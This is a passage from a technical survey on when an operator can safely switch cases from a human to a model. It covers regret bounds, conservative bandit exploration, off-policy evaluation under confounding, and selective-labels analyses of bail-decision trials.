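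The proof follows the total weight $W_t$, which starts at 1. Write $d_t = r_{m,t} - r_{h,t}$ for the model's lead on case $t$. The operator's expected gain over the human on that case is $p_t d_t$, and the update multiplies the total weight by $1 + \eta p_t d_t$, which is at most $e^{\eta p_t d_t}$. Over all $T$ cases,

$$\log W_{T+1} \le \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t d_t.$$

The total weight can't fall below the human's fixed share, $1-\eta$, however badly the model does. The expected gain over the human is therefore at least $\log(1-\eta)/\eta$. If $\eta$ is at most one half, this bound is never below $-2\log 2$, or about −1.4, so the expected regret against the human is at most 1.4 correct answers.

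The total weight is also at least as large as the model's own weight. Since $\log(1+z) \ge z - z^2$ for $z \ge -1/2$, the logarithm of the model's final weight is at least $\log\eta + \eta\sum d_t - \eta^2 T$. Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$\text{regret against the model} \le \eta T + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = \tfrac12\sqrt{\log T/T}$, the right-hand side is at most $2\sqrt{T\log T}$ for large $T$, which is about 7,400 when $T$ is one million. In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) give the proof for any number of alternatives to the default. They use the method to choose between a shared model and models trained for particular times of day.

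These guarantees hold for any sequence of cases, stationary or not. Ordinary learning algorithms don't provide them, as an example from Even-Dar and colleagues shows. Suppose the human is right on every odd case and the model on every even case, so that each is right half the time. A standard algorithm shifts weight towards whichever has just been right and is about to be wrong, so it ends up behind both by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. Under Prod, a win over the human followed by a loss multiplies the model's weight by $(1+\eta)(1-\eta) = 1-\eta^2$, slightly less than 1, so a model that only alternates wins with the human gradually loses its share.

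Sani and colleagues also allow the existing strategy to learn as it goes, so they don't assume the human's skill is fixed. They conclude that an operator can replace an existing solution "at a negligible price". However, their definition requires the human to learn as well from watching outcomes as from doing the work, because the existing strategy may depend on past rewards but not on who did the work.

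### Why bandit feedback forces a choice

Prod's update uses both the human's and the model's reward on every case. Under bandit feedback, the operator sees only the reward of whichever one handled the case, and no update rule can make up for the missing reward. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if a rule's worst-case regret against one option is $R$, its worst-case regret against some other option must be at least of order $T/R$. So if a rule's regret against the human stays constant as $T$ grows, its regret against some better model must grow in proportion to $T$.

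For a million cases and a permitted regret of 10 against the human, $T/R$ is 100,000. This figure leaves out constant factors. With the loose constants in Lattimore's proof, the theorem guarantees only about 1,300.

Suppose the model is worse than the human by 0.1 per case. To keep its regret at 10, the operator can give the model only about 100 cases. Distinguishing a model that is 0.1 worse from one that is 0.1 better also takes on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ live cases, so the operator has to stop at about the point where the evidence becomes useful. If the model is in fact 0.1 better, the records so far may look much the same, and the operator will again stop after roughly 100 cases, losing 0.1 per case on nearly all of the million cases.

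For a general gap $D$, the operator is limited to about $R/D$ live cases but needs about $1/D^2$ to detect the gap. The limit is too low when $D$ is below $1/R$, and an operator who misses a gap of about that size loses $DT$, or about $T/R$. Lattimore makes this comparison more carefully, and the argument applies even in a stationary setting.

The result is tight up to constants. Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, gives each option an uncertainty bonus and subtracts a handicap. Both depend on how much regret the operator will accept against that option. If the operator accepts a regret of 10 against the human and 100,000 against the model, the model's bonus disappears after 100 live cases and its handicap is 0.1, so the operator is in effect willing to ignore any model that beats the human by less than ten percentage points.

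Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". An operator could choose a more even split and accept regret of order 1,000 against both, but could then no longer promise that service won't get noticeably worse.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes one exception, a method with constant regret against the baseline under bandit feedback, assuming the baseline chooses every option with some positive probability. An organisation that already sends 2% of its cases to the model could use this method to decide whether to send more, because continuing as before would keep producing evidence. The method doesn't help an organisation that has never used the model.

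### Testing first, then switching

Under full information in Reid and colleagues' sense, the operator can finish testing the model before it takes any risk. In a stationary setting, it can achieve nearly what Prod does by simplifying the earlier rule of deferring to the human by default, so that it switches only once:

1. The human serves every case, and the operator scores both the human's answer and the model's.
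2. After each case, the operator computes the model's average lead over the $n$ cases so far.
3. If that lead exceeds $\sqrt{4\log T/n}$, the operator gives all remaining cases to the model.

The paired test compares the human and the model on the same cases. Suppose first that the model is no better than the human. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its lead passes the threshold after any particular number of cases is at most $1/T^2$. The operator checks at most $T$ times, so the probability that it ever switches by mistake is at most $1/T$. A mistaken switch loses at most one correct answer per case, or $T$ in total, so the expected regret against the human is at most $T \times 1/T = 1$.

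Now suppose the model is better by $D$. The operator will probably switch when $n$ is near $4\log T/D^2$, and will almost certainly have switched by $16\log T/D^2$, when the threshold has fallen to half the model's true lead. The operator loses $D$ on each case before the switch, so the regret against the model is at most about $16\log T/D$. The regret also can't exceed $DT$, the loss from never switching. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when $D = 4\sqrt{\log T/T}$, where both equal $4\sqrt{T\log T}$.

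In the running example, with a million cases and a lead of 0.05, the switch comes after about 22,000 cases, and the delay loses about 1,100 correct answers. Prod takes much longer to shift because it does not rely on the future resembling the past.

The table gives the worst-case figures for a million cases. Those in the last row leave out constants.

| Feedback | Rule | Regret against the human | Regret against a better model |
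|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided full information | Prod | at most 1.4 | at most 7,400 |
| Full information, stationary setting | test, then switch | at most 1 | at most 14,900 |
| Bandit | any rule limited to 10 against the human | 10 | order of 100,000 |

Like the earlier default rule, this one needs scores only before the switch, while the human serves, so it also works under review-only feedback if someone scores the human's answers.

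Likewise, the operator would not notice if the model got worse after the switch. The derivation also assumes that the model does as well in live use as it did in the test.

Anderson and Leith (2019), in *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently*, give a similar rule for settings that may change. In their example, a person and a recommender system each propose a time to leave for work every morning, and the system serves as a safety net for the person's judgement. The rule can be set to favour one of the two while their total scores are close. It switches entirely to the other when the other leads by a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{t}$, and can switch back later. Like Prod, it needs both scores every time.

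### How many cases the test needs

An operator can also plan a single look at the results. Suppose it will switch if the model's average lead over $n$ cases is at least $\ell$, and it wants a chance of at most $\delta$ of doing so when the model is no better. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n = \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\ell^2}.$$

For a lead of 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, this is about 3,700 cases. Halving the lead quadruples the number, while reducing the chance of error from 1% to one in a million only triples it.

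This formula protects users from a bad switch, but a good model can still fail the test. If the model's true lead is exactly 0.05, the observed lead after 3,700 cases has only about an even chance of reaching 0.05. To also limit the chance of wrongly rejecting such a model to 1%, the operator needs about 14,700 cases and should switch if the observed lead is at least 0.025.

As before, Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a real test can be much shorter. If the human is right on 90% of cases, the model is right on 95%, and their mistakes are independent, then exactly one of them is right on only 14% of cases. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference is zero. A normal approximation then gives about 300 cases instead of 3,700, and 1,200 instead of 14,700. An unpaired comparison would lose this advantage whenever the human and the model tend to fail on the same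 difficult cases.

Checking repeatedly makes a model more likely to pass by luck. If the operator checks after every case but uses the threshold for a single check, a model exactly as good as the human will eventually pass, given enough cases, and a slightly worse one can have far more than a 1% chance of passing. The simplest remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of planned checks. With 100 checks, the number of cases needed rises from 3,700 to about 7,400.

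*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to adjust the margin of error for checking the results after every case. The simpler one combines Hoeffding's inequality with an allowance for each check, which adds a term to the margin that grows like $\log n$. A more careful analysis reduces this to $\log\log n$, which grows much more slowly. With either method, an operator can stop as soon as the evidence is good enough.

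### Paying for live trials with a permitted loss

None of this helps the news site, which has only bandit feedback. Lattimore's theorem rules out constant regret against the editor unless the site accepts the risk of missing a much better model. The site can instead allow a loss that grows with the number of cases but always stays below a fixed percentage.

Wu and colleagues study this approach, known as conservative exploration. Their example is a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_m$ be the average rewards of the human and the model, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted loss as a fraction of the human's reward. If $a_s$ is whoever serves case $s$, the constraint is

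$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_h\,t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 1 to } T.$$

Wu and colleagues define the budget as the left side minus the right side. It consists of reward already earned, unlike the budget for human work in Reid and colleagues' problem. Each case the human serves adds $\alpha\mu_h$ to it. Each case the model serves changes it by $\mu_m - (1-\alpha)\mu_h$, which is negative if the model is worse than the human by more than the permitted percentage.

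The operator doesn't know $\mu_m$, so it must assume the lowest value consistent with the evidence, which is zero for an untested model. With a permitted loss of 5%, a live case could fall $0.95\mu_h$ short of the required average, while a human-served case exceeds it by only $0.05\mu_h$. The human therefore has to serve 19 cases to offset each live case, which gives the model 5% of the cases, the same share as in an ordinary A/B test that sends it 5% of the traffic.

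Wu and colleagues compare two ways of managing the budget. In BudgetFirst, the human serves until the budget has grown enough to cover the largest regret that a standard bandit algorithm could incur over the whole run, and then that algorithm takes over. If the largest regret is 1,000 and the human is right on 90% of cases, the human has to serve $1{,}000/(0.05 \times 0.9)$, or about 22,000 cases, before the model serves any.

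Conservative UCB uses its budget as it accumulates. On each case, it finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound. If that is the model, it calculates what the budget would be after this case, using the lowest plausible estimate of the model's skill. If the result is not negative, the model handles the case. Otherwise, the human handles it and the budget grows.

As evidence about the model accumulates, each live case needs fewer human cases to offset its risk. Suppose the human is right on 90% of cases and the model on 95%, the permitted loss is 5%, and the operator accepts a 1% chance that its confidence bounds fail. Suppose also that the model's observed average stays at 95%. With the simpler of Wu and colleagues' margins, the pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy stays at zero for the first 34 live cases, and the human serves about 650 cases to offset them. The estimate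 then rises, and after about 1,850 live cases no more human cases are needed to offset the model's risk. By then the human has served about 3,100 cases. The total is around 5,000 cases, whereas an A/B test with 5% of the traffic would need 37,000 to give the model as many live cases.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint throughout. For a single model, its regret against the better of the two is at most of order

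$$\sqrt{TL} + \frac{L}{\alpha\mu_h},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual bandit regret and the second is the price of caution. BudgetFirst has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}/(\alpha\mu_h)$, apart from logarithms, so it multiplies the usual regret by the factor that Conservative UCB only adds. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_h)$ is about 22.

They also prove that any rule that satisfies the constraint has, in some setting, regret at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ or $1/(\alpha\mu_h)$, whichever is larger. This remains true if the constraint applies only to the final total.

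The lower bound is closely related to Lattimore's theorem. If the human gets 900,000 of a million cases right, a permitted loss of 5% is 45,000 correct answers. Dividing $T$ by 45,000 gives 22, the same as $1/(\alpha\mu_h)$. If the operator permitted a total loss of only 10, the same division would give 100,000 again. Conservative exploration is therefore feasible because a small percentage of a large number of cases permits a large total loss, though users may not find that loss acceptable.

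In simulations, Wu and colleagues gave the default option an average reward of 0.5 and the four alternatives average rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With a permitted loss of 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an unconstrained algorithm. BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore. Unbalanced MOSS had low regret, but it explored heavily and broke the constraint in the early rounds, because its guarantee covers only the final total.

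Wu and colleagues first assume that the operator knows the human's average reward, which is reasonable if the human has done the work for years. They then drop the assumption and find that the regret has the same order. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, notes that bounding the human's and the model's rewards separately can count the same estimation error twice. Bounding the difference between them instead made the algorithm fall back on the baseline far less often. The gain resembles that of a paired test, although here it comes from what the two estimates have in common.

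When cases have visible features, the operator can learn which ones the model can safely handle and use it for those. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to rewards that depend linearly on features. They prove that the number of cases the algorithm gives to the baseline out of caution stays below a limit that doesn't grow with $T$.

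### Who bears the permitted loss

A constraint on the running total protects the operator better than the people it serves. Nineteen good answers from the human can offset one bad answer from the model, but the person who gets the bad answer may not have received any of the good ones. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) imposes the stricter condition that the expected reward on every case stays above the chosen percentage of the baseline's. The paper gives clinical trials as an example, where a good average across patients does little for a patient who was harmed.

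The algorithm explores by making small random changes to the baseline action. This can work for a drug dose, which a doctor can alter by a few percent, but an operator choosing between a human's answer and an untested model's has no intermediate option. The operator could pick the model with a probability of 5%, which satisfies the condition before the draw, but if the model is drawn, the person being served gets its answer in full. If the condition applies after the draw, the operator can never use an untested model that might score zero.

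*SHPRR* (2026) tightens the constraint differently, by limiting the actual loss instead of the expected loss. If the human is right on 90% of cases, each wrong answer from a model on trial takes 0.9 from the allowance, and each right answer restores 0.1. An unlucky run can therefore end a good model's trial, but the operator knows that the loss measured during the trial, relative to the human's average, has stayed within the limit.

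### Asking the human when unsure

The methods so far hand a case to the human when the running total requires it. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) instead bases this decision on how uncertain the learner is about the case. The learner is a model that improves during use and chooses among several actions, such as possible diagnoses.

For each case, the learner finds the action with the highest optimistic estimate and calculates a pessimistic estimate for the same action. If the two differ by at least a threshold $\Delta$, it asks the human, who takes over. If they are closer, it acts alone. Su and colleagues consider three kinds of feedback from the human:

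- In MixUCB-I, the learner sees only which action the human took.
- In MixUCB-II, it also sees the reward.
- In MixUCB-III, the human estimates the reward of every possible action.

If rewards are linear in the features and the estimates are valid, any action the learner takes alone has an expected reward within $\Delta$ of the best available action's. The number of requests to the human is at most of order $d^2\log T/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights to learn. A smaller $\Delta$ makes each action safer but requires many more requests. The guarantee applies to each case separately, so with a fixed $\Delta$ the total regret against a good human could still grow in proportion to $T$.

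Su and colleagues compared the three versions with LinUCB, a standard algorithm that never asks for help, on artificial data and three real datasets, in runs of roughly 300 cases. On the artificial data, MixUCB-I stopped asking for help after about 100 cases and the other two after fewer than 30. None of the three had the very low or negative rewards that LinUCB received while exploring. But MixUCB-I and MixUCB-II received less total reward than LinUCB, because the simulated human often chose poor actions.

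The real datasets covered a feeding robot that picks up food, heart disease diagnosis, and medical image classification. MixUCB-I and MixUCB-II did better on them than MixUCB-III, although MixUCB-III gets the most information from each request. Rewards in these tasks were not linear in the features, which hurt the methods that relied most on predicting rewards, and learning which action the human would choose worked better. In the two medical tasks, the simulated human always gave the correct label, so those tests show how the method performs with a doctor who makes no mistakes.

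These experiments also establish less about safety because their thresholds were large. They were 0.5 for the robot and 0.625 for the medical tasks, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Even if the linear assumption had held, the guarantee would have allowed an action with a 30% chance of success when another had an 80% chance. The low number of requests is encouraging, but a hospital would want a much smaller threshold, and dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the theoretical limit on requests by a hundred.

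MixUCB shows that, even without seeing any reward, an operator can learn from cases the human serves. In MixUCB-I, the learner sees only the human's choice in those cases and treats it as a sign that the chosen action is probably a good one. Su and colleagues note that if the learner ignored these choices, it might never become confident enough to stop asking the human.

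## What do human decisions reveal about a model never used?

Conservative exploration assumes that an untested model might score zero. An operator with good records can often rule that out, because the human has sometimes made the same choice the model would have made. To find out how often, the operator runs the model on past cases and compares its choices with the human's. Off-policy evaluation uses the records of one way of choosing to estimate how another would have performed.

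Suppose a doctor chose treatments for 1,000 patients, and a model now makes its own choice for each of them from the same records. The two agree on 800 patients, of whom 720 recovered. Of the other 200, 160 recovered on the doctor's treatment, so the doctor's recovery rate is 88%. If the model had chosen the treatments, the 800 patients would have had the same treatment and the same outcomes, as long as using the model changed nothing else. The outcomes of the model's choices for the other 200 are unknown, and anywhere from none to all of those patients might have recovered. The model's recovery rate therefore lies between 72% and 92%.

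The width of this range, 20 percentage points, is the share of cases on which the two disagree. The records can't show which of them is better, but switching to the model would have gained at most 4 points or lost at most 16. The model would have beaten the doctor only if its treatments had worked for more than 160 of the 200 patients.

### When one answer reveals the other

Now suppose the task is to decide whether each patient has a disease, and a later test always gives the true answer. The numbers are the same, with "recovered" replaced by "correct". When the doctor and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The doctor was right on 160 of the 200 disagreements, so the model was right on the other 40, and its score is exactly 76%. Bandit feedback here amounts to full information, as in Dang and colleagues' two-answer case.

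If there are more than two possible diagnoses and only one is correct, the model is still wrong on the 160 cases the doctor got right. On the other 40, it may have been right or made a different mistake. If the records show only that the doctor was wrong on those 40, the model's score is between 72% and 76%, which still shows that the doctor is better. This inference doesn't work for treatments, because two different treatments might both have worked, or neither.

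The number of possible answers also determines how many more mistakes bandit feedback can cause for someone learning the task from scratch. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) compares a learner who sees the correct label after every guess with one who is told only whether the guess was right. It assumes that some rule in a known set always gives the correct label, and it counts mistakes in the worst case. With $k$ labels, bandit feedback multiplies the smallest achievable number of mistakes by at most about $k$, and for some problems the factor is that large. If the learner may not randomise, the factor can reach about $k \log k$.

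### Weighting the cases where the two agree

For treatments, narrowing the range to a single figure takes assumptions about the 200 disagreements. The simplest estimate uses only the 800 agreements, where 90% of patients recovered. That would put the model ahead of the doctor, but the comparison is unfair if the two agree mostly on easy cases. Suppose the records distinguish routine patients from difficult ones:

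| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, same treatment chosen | 600 | 570 |
| Difficult, same treatment chosen | 200 | 150 |
| Difficult, different treatments chosen | 200 | 160 |

The doctor chose the same treatment as the model for every routine patient but for only half of the difficult ones. Each difficult patient who got the model's treatment should therefore count twice, once for themselves and once for a similar patient who got a different treatment. The estimate for the model becomes $570 + 2 \times 150 = 870$ recoveries, or 87%, slightly below the doctor's rate.

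This is the inverse-propensity estimator. Let $h_i$ be the human's choice on case $i$, $m_i$ the model's choice, $r_i$ the recorded reward, and $p_i$ the probability that the human makes the model's choice on a case with those features. For $n$ cases, the estimated average reward of the model is

$$\hat V_{\text{IP}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\,h_i = m_i} \frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

When the past choices came from software, the operator may know $p_i$ exactly. When they came from a person, the operator has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in them can greatly distort the result. If the operator put $p_i$ at 0.4 for difficult patients instead of 0.5, the estimate would rise to 94.5%, above the 92% maximum consistent with the records.

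A doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by adding a prediction $\hat q_i$ of the reward that the model's choice would earn on each case:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat q_i + \sum_{i:\,h_i = m_i} \frac{r_i - \hat q_i}{p_i}\right).$$

The first sum uses the predictions uncorrected. The second corrects them using the cases where the human made the model's choice and the true reward was recorded. Suppose the operator predicts a 95% recovery rate for routine patients, which is right, and 85% for difficult ones, which is too high. The predictions add up to 910 recoveries. Among the 200 difficult patients who got the model's treatment, 150 recovered instead of the predicted 170, and doubling that shortfall of 20 lowers the total to the correct 870. If instead the predictions are right and the probabilities are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate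 is again 87%.

In practice both will be slightly wrong, but the combined error depends on the product of the two errors. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that each error only needs to shrink like $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 cases, two errors of about 0.1 would give a combined error of about 0.01.

### When the human never does what the model would do

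Both estimators need overlap, which means that on every kind of case the human must sometimes do what the model would do. Suppose that 100 of the difficult patients are very old, and that the model would operate on all of them but the doctor never does. The doctor then made the model's choice for 200 of the other 300 difficult patients, so each of those counts 1.5 times. The inverse-propensity estimate is $570 + 1.5 \times 150 = 795$ recoveries, or 79.5%. This treats the 100 oldest patients as if the operation would have saved none of them, but the true figure could be anywhere from 79.5% to 89.5%. A doubly robust estimator would use a prediction for these patients, but the records contain no operations on them that could correct it.

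This failure is common where the human is good at the job. When only one of the two possible decisions reveals the outcome, people who are very easy for a human to place in the other class never enter the data (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). Similarly, no one can estimate the effect of a prediction that never occurs in the data (*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, 2026).

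Rare agreement between the doctor and the model is nearly as much of a problem as no agreement. If the doctor makes the model's choice for one patient in a hundred, that patient's outcome gets a weight of 100, and a single recovery or death can change the estimate substantially. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

Where overlap is good, old records can make live trials safer. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) studies software that improves its own policy. Before trying a new policy, the software uses weighted records of earlier ones to compute a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's reward. It tries the new policy only if the running total would still satisfy a constraint like Wu and colleagues', and otherwise uses the baseline. A candidate that resembles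 earlier policies can therefore pass without an initial allowance for a score of zero. But the candidate's actions have to overlap with those of earlier policies, so a human who always does the same thing supplies few useful records.

### When the human knows something that the records leave out

The estimators also work only if the records contain everything that influences both the human's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call an unrecorded influence on both a hidden confounder. For example, the doctor might notice that a patient looks too frail for the model's treatment, which isn't in the records, and choose something gentler. The patients who got the model's treatment would then be the ones it suited, so their recovery rate would be a poor guide to how the rest would have done on it.

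The yes-or-no version of the example shows how large the error can be, because the model's true score is known. Suppose the diagnoses have the same split into routine and difficult cases. On difficult cases where the doctor agreed with the model, the model was right 75% of the time. The inverse-propensity estimator applies the same rate to the difficult cases where the doctor disagreed, which gives an overall score of 87%. But the model was right on only 40 of those 200 cases, or 20%, and its true overall score was 76%. The doctor could tell when the model's answer was wrong, using something that the label "difficult" does not capture. In general, a human who is good at judging when the model is right will make it look better than it is, because the estimator scores the model only on choices the human endorsed.

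No amount of data on the same features would reveal this error, but an operator can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. One way to do this is the marginal sensitivity model, described by Guerdan and colleagues, in which the unrecorded information changes the odds of the human's choice by at most a factor $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda = 1$ means no hidden confounding. For the difficult patients, the success rate of the model's treatment on the disagreements must then lie between $75\%/\Lambda$ and $75\% \times \Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 1.1$, this range is 68% to 82.5%, and the model's overall score lies between 85.6% and 88.5%. Even such weak confounding makes it impossible to say whether the model is better than the doctor. For the diagnoses, $\Lambda$ would have to be at least 3.75 for the range to include the true rate.

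The data cannot determine $\Lambda$, so someone has to choose it from knowledge of the task. But a claim that hidden information has limited influence is usually easier to defend than a claim that it has none.

### Learning from old decisions when to use the model

Old records that can be used to score a model can also be used to train one and to decide which cases it should get. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) start from a log of human choices and their rewards. They use it to train a model by maximising an inverse-propensity estimate, and to train a router that sends each new case to the human or the model. The router maximises a similar estimate, which counts a case sent to the human as the recorded reward minus the cost of the human's time. Training the model and router together lets the model concentrate on cases that the human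 handles badly.

To test this, Gao and colleagues turned datasets with known correct labels into logs. In each log, a human picks a label and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The log omits the rewards for the other labels, but the researchers know the correct labels and can score any choice. They capped the weights at 10. On images labelled by 18 crowd workers, with 0.3 deducted for each human decision, the total reward on the test set was 53.8 for the workers alone, 66.5 for the model alone, and 79.2 for the jointly trained pair. Giving the model more capacity raised its total to 77.7 and the pair's to 86.4, so the human added less as the model improved.

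In a second test, five workers classified texts into two categories, and their time was free. The workers earned 250.3 on average and the model 231.2. The jointly trained pair only matched the workers, at 250.3. A version that could also choose which worker to ask reached 270.4, partly because it never asked one who was right only 64% of the time. Because there were only two categories, these logs revealed the correct answer every time, so a method that used this could have trained the model on full information.

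Gao and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders, and leave the case where humans see more than the algorithm to later work. One successor, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), uses the same kind of log and takes the probabilities from the human's past behaviour. Another, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023), drops the assumption of no hidden confounders because it may rarely hold for data that people generate, and treats the human's extra knowledge as a reason to defer to the human. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* evaluates an already trained model. It bounds the model's effect using data from a randomised trial and assumptions about how the human would respond to the model.

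### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

In some tasks the records are less complete than in the medical example, because one of the human's choices prevents the outcome from being observed. A court learns whether someone commits a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only by hiring them. This is called the selective labels problem, and it means the operator cannot score even the human on the cases the human turned down.

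*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that naive methods, which ignore this confounding, produce inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. At a child-welfare hotline, the outcome is visible only if a worker decides to investigate a call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) hid outcomes in the same way in simulated data and found that this reduced the performance of every method that learned from outcomes, with the largest drop for a learning-to-defer method.

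The evaluation is easier than it looks because the operator only needs the difference in accuracy between the human and the model. Whether someone would offend if released is a yes-or-no question, so when a judge releases someone, the outcome shows whether the judge and the model were each right. When both would detain, nobody knows whether they were right, but the difference is zero because they made the same decision. The difference is unknown only when the judge detains someone the model would have released.

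Counts from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, show how much this helps. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare a judge with the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores an arrested person's risk from their age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. (Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay it.) These are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

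| | Formula recommends release | Formula recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge orders release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge set cash bail in 238 cases, or 25.2% of the total, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Calculating separate ranges for the judge's error rate and the formula's, then subtracting one from the other, would give a range 50 points wide. But the formula agreed with the judge in 149 of the 238 cases, so the unknown outcomes there don't affect the difference between the two error rates. In the other 89 cases, or 9.4% of the total, either the judge or the formula was wrong. Each of these cases can move the difference in either direction, so the range is 19 points wide.

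Guerdan and colleagues developed this cancellation into a general method that also works with assumptions such as the marginal sensitivity model. They used it to examine whether an algorithm alone would have done better than doctors who could consult its score when deciding whom to enrol in a programme for people at high risk. The data were a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records. The method indicated that the algorithm would more often have been wrong about the patients it turned away, in every group examined except white patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges for the doctors and the algorithm supported the same conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over.

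### What the Wisconsin trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow the range further by using the trial's second half, another 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. The formula never made a decision by itself in either half. But because cases were assigned to the halves at random, the proportion of people who would offend if released should be the same in both, so information from one half limits what could be true in the other. When the judge saw the recommendations, they set cash bail against the formula's advice in only 70 cases (7.4%). If unnecessary bail and mistaken release count as equally bad, the range for the difference between judge and formula is then at most about 15 points wide.

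The same reasoning gives an exact answer to the simpler question of whether seeing the recommendation helped the judge. Each additional person released who would not offend is one fewer person given unnecessary bail, so the releases alone show the change in both kinds of error. The trial found no significant improvement.

The formula was so much harsher than the judge that some comparisons were decisive, although a range 15 points wide could easily have included zero. The clearest comparison is for new violent crime, for which about 5% of people in the trial were arrested. If that rate also held for the 195 people whom the judge released against the formula's advice, the formula was wrong about 185 of them and the judge about 10. Even if the formula had been right about all 89 people in the opposite cell, it would have made about 86 more mistakes than the judge, or 9 points more. The full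 estimates, which also use case features, also show that the formula alone had a significantly higher error rate for violent crime.

The result depends on how much weight an unnecessary bail decision is given relative to releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear in court. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge if that weight was at least 0.35. For failing to appear, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the evidence was inconclusive. It did not favour the formula at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

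Ben-Michael and colleagues then used the same records to evaluate a model that had played no part in the trial. They gave Llama 3, an open language model, the formula's inputs for each person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also would have set unnecessary bail much more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is well behind current models, so the result is little evidence about them, but anyone with the records could compute a range for a newer model. The researchers present their results as an illustration because the data are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

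### A case where the range is almost useless

The human and the formula disagreed more in a related trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges set cash bail against the formula's recommendation in 52.7% of cases where they did not see it and 46.1% of cases where they did. With this much disagreement, the calculation used for Wisconsin gives a range for the difference in error rates that could be as much as 92 points wide. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that bounds are always available but may be too wide to support any recommendation.

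Imai and colleagues instead argue that hidden confounding is unlikely in Utah, because the judges made these decisions from a file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything in it. The file contained the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, any criminal history that the judge looked up and, in half the cases, the formula's output. To adjust for the officers' accounts, which are free text, the researchers used a language model's internal representation of each one. If the argument holds, they can estimate how well the formula would do alone as a single figure rather than a range.

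Imai and colleagues also change what counts as a good decision. The Wisconsin analysis treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after release, even if bail would not have prevented the offence. They instead let a decision's value depend on what would have happened under each alternative, so bail that prevents a crime can count for more than bail that makes no difference. No record contains both outcomes for the same person, but they can still estimate the average value if the contributions of the separate outcomes add up and there are no hidden confounders.

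If a judge's decision depends only on what is in the file, identical files should lead to identical decisions, so an analyst who has the complete file will find little overlap, meaning few similar cases that were decided differently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both a complete file and overlap for its exact results, and it offers only ranges if the judge sees more than the records contain. The analyst needs decisions to vary for reasons unrelated to the person being judged, such as which judge was on duty.

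### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It works best where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that all judges see similar people.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people and 18 of those released offend, while a strict judge releases 70 and 11 offend. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all on record, and has the model pick the 20 riskiest to detain, which leaves 70 released. If those 20 include 9 of the 18 offenders, 9 offenders remain among the 70. The model would then release as many people as the strict judge with a lower crime rate, and the analyst knows this without guessing any missing outcomes.

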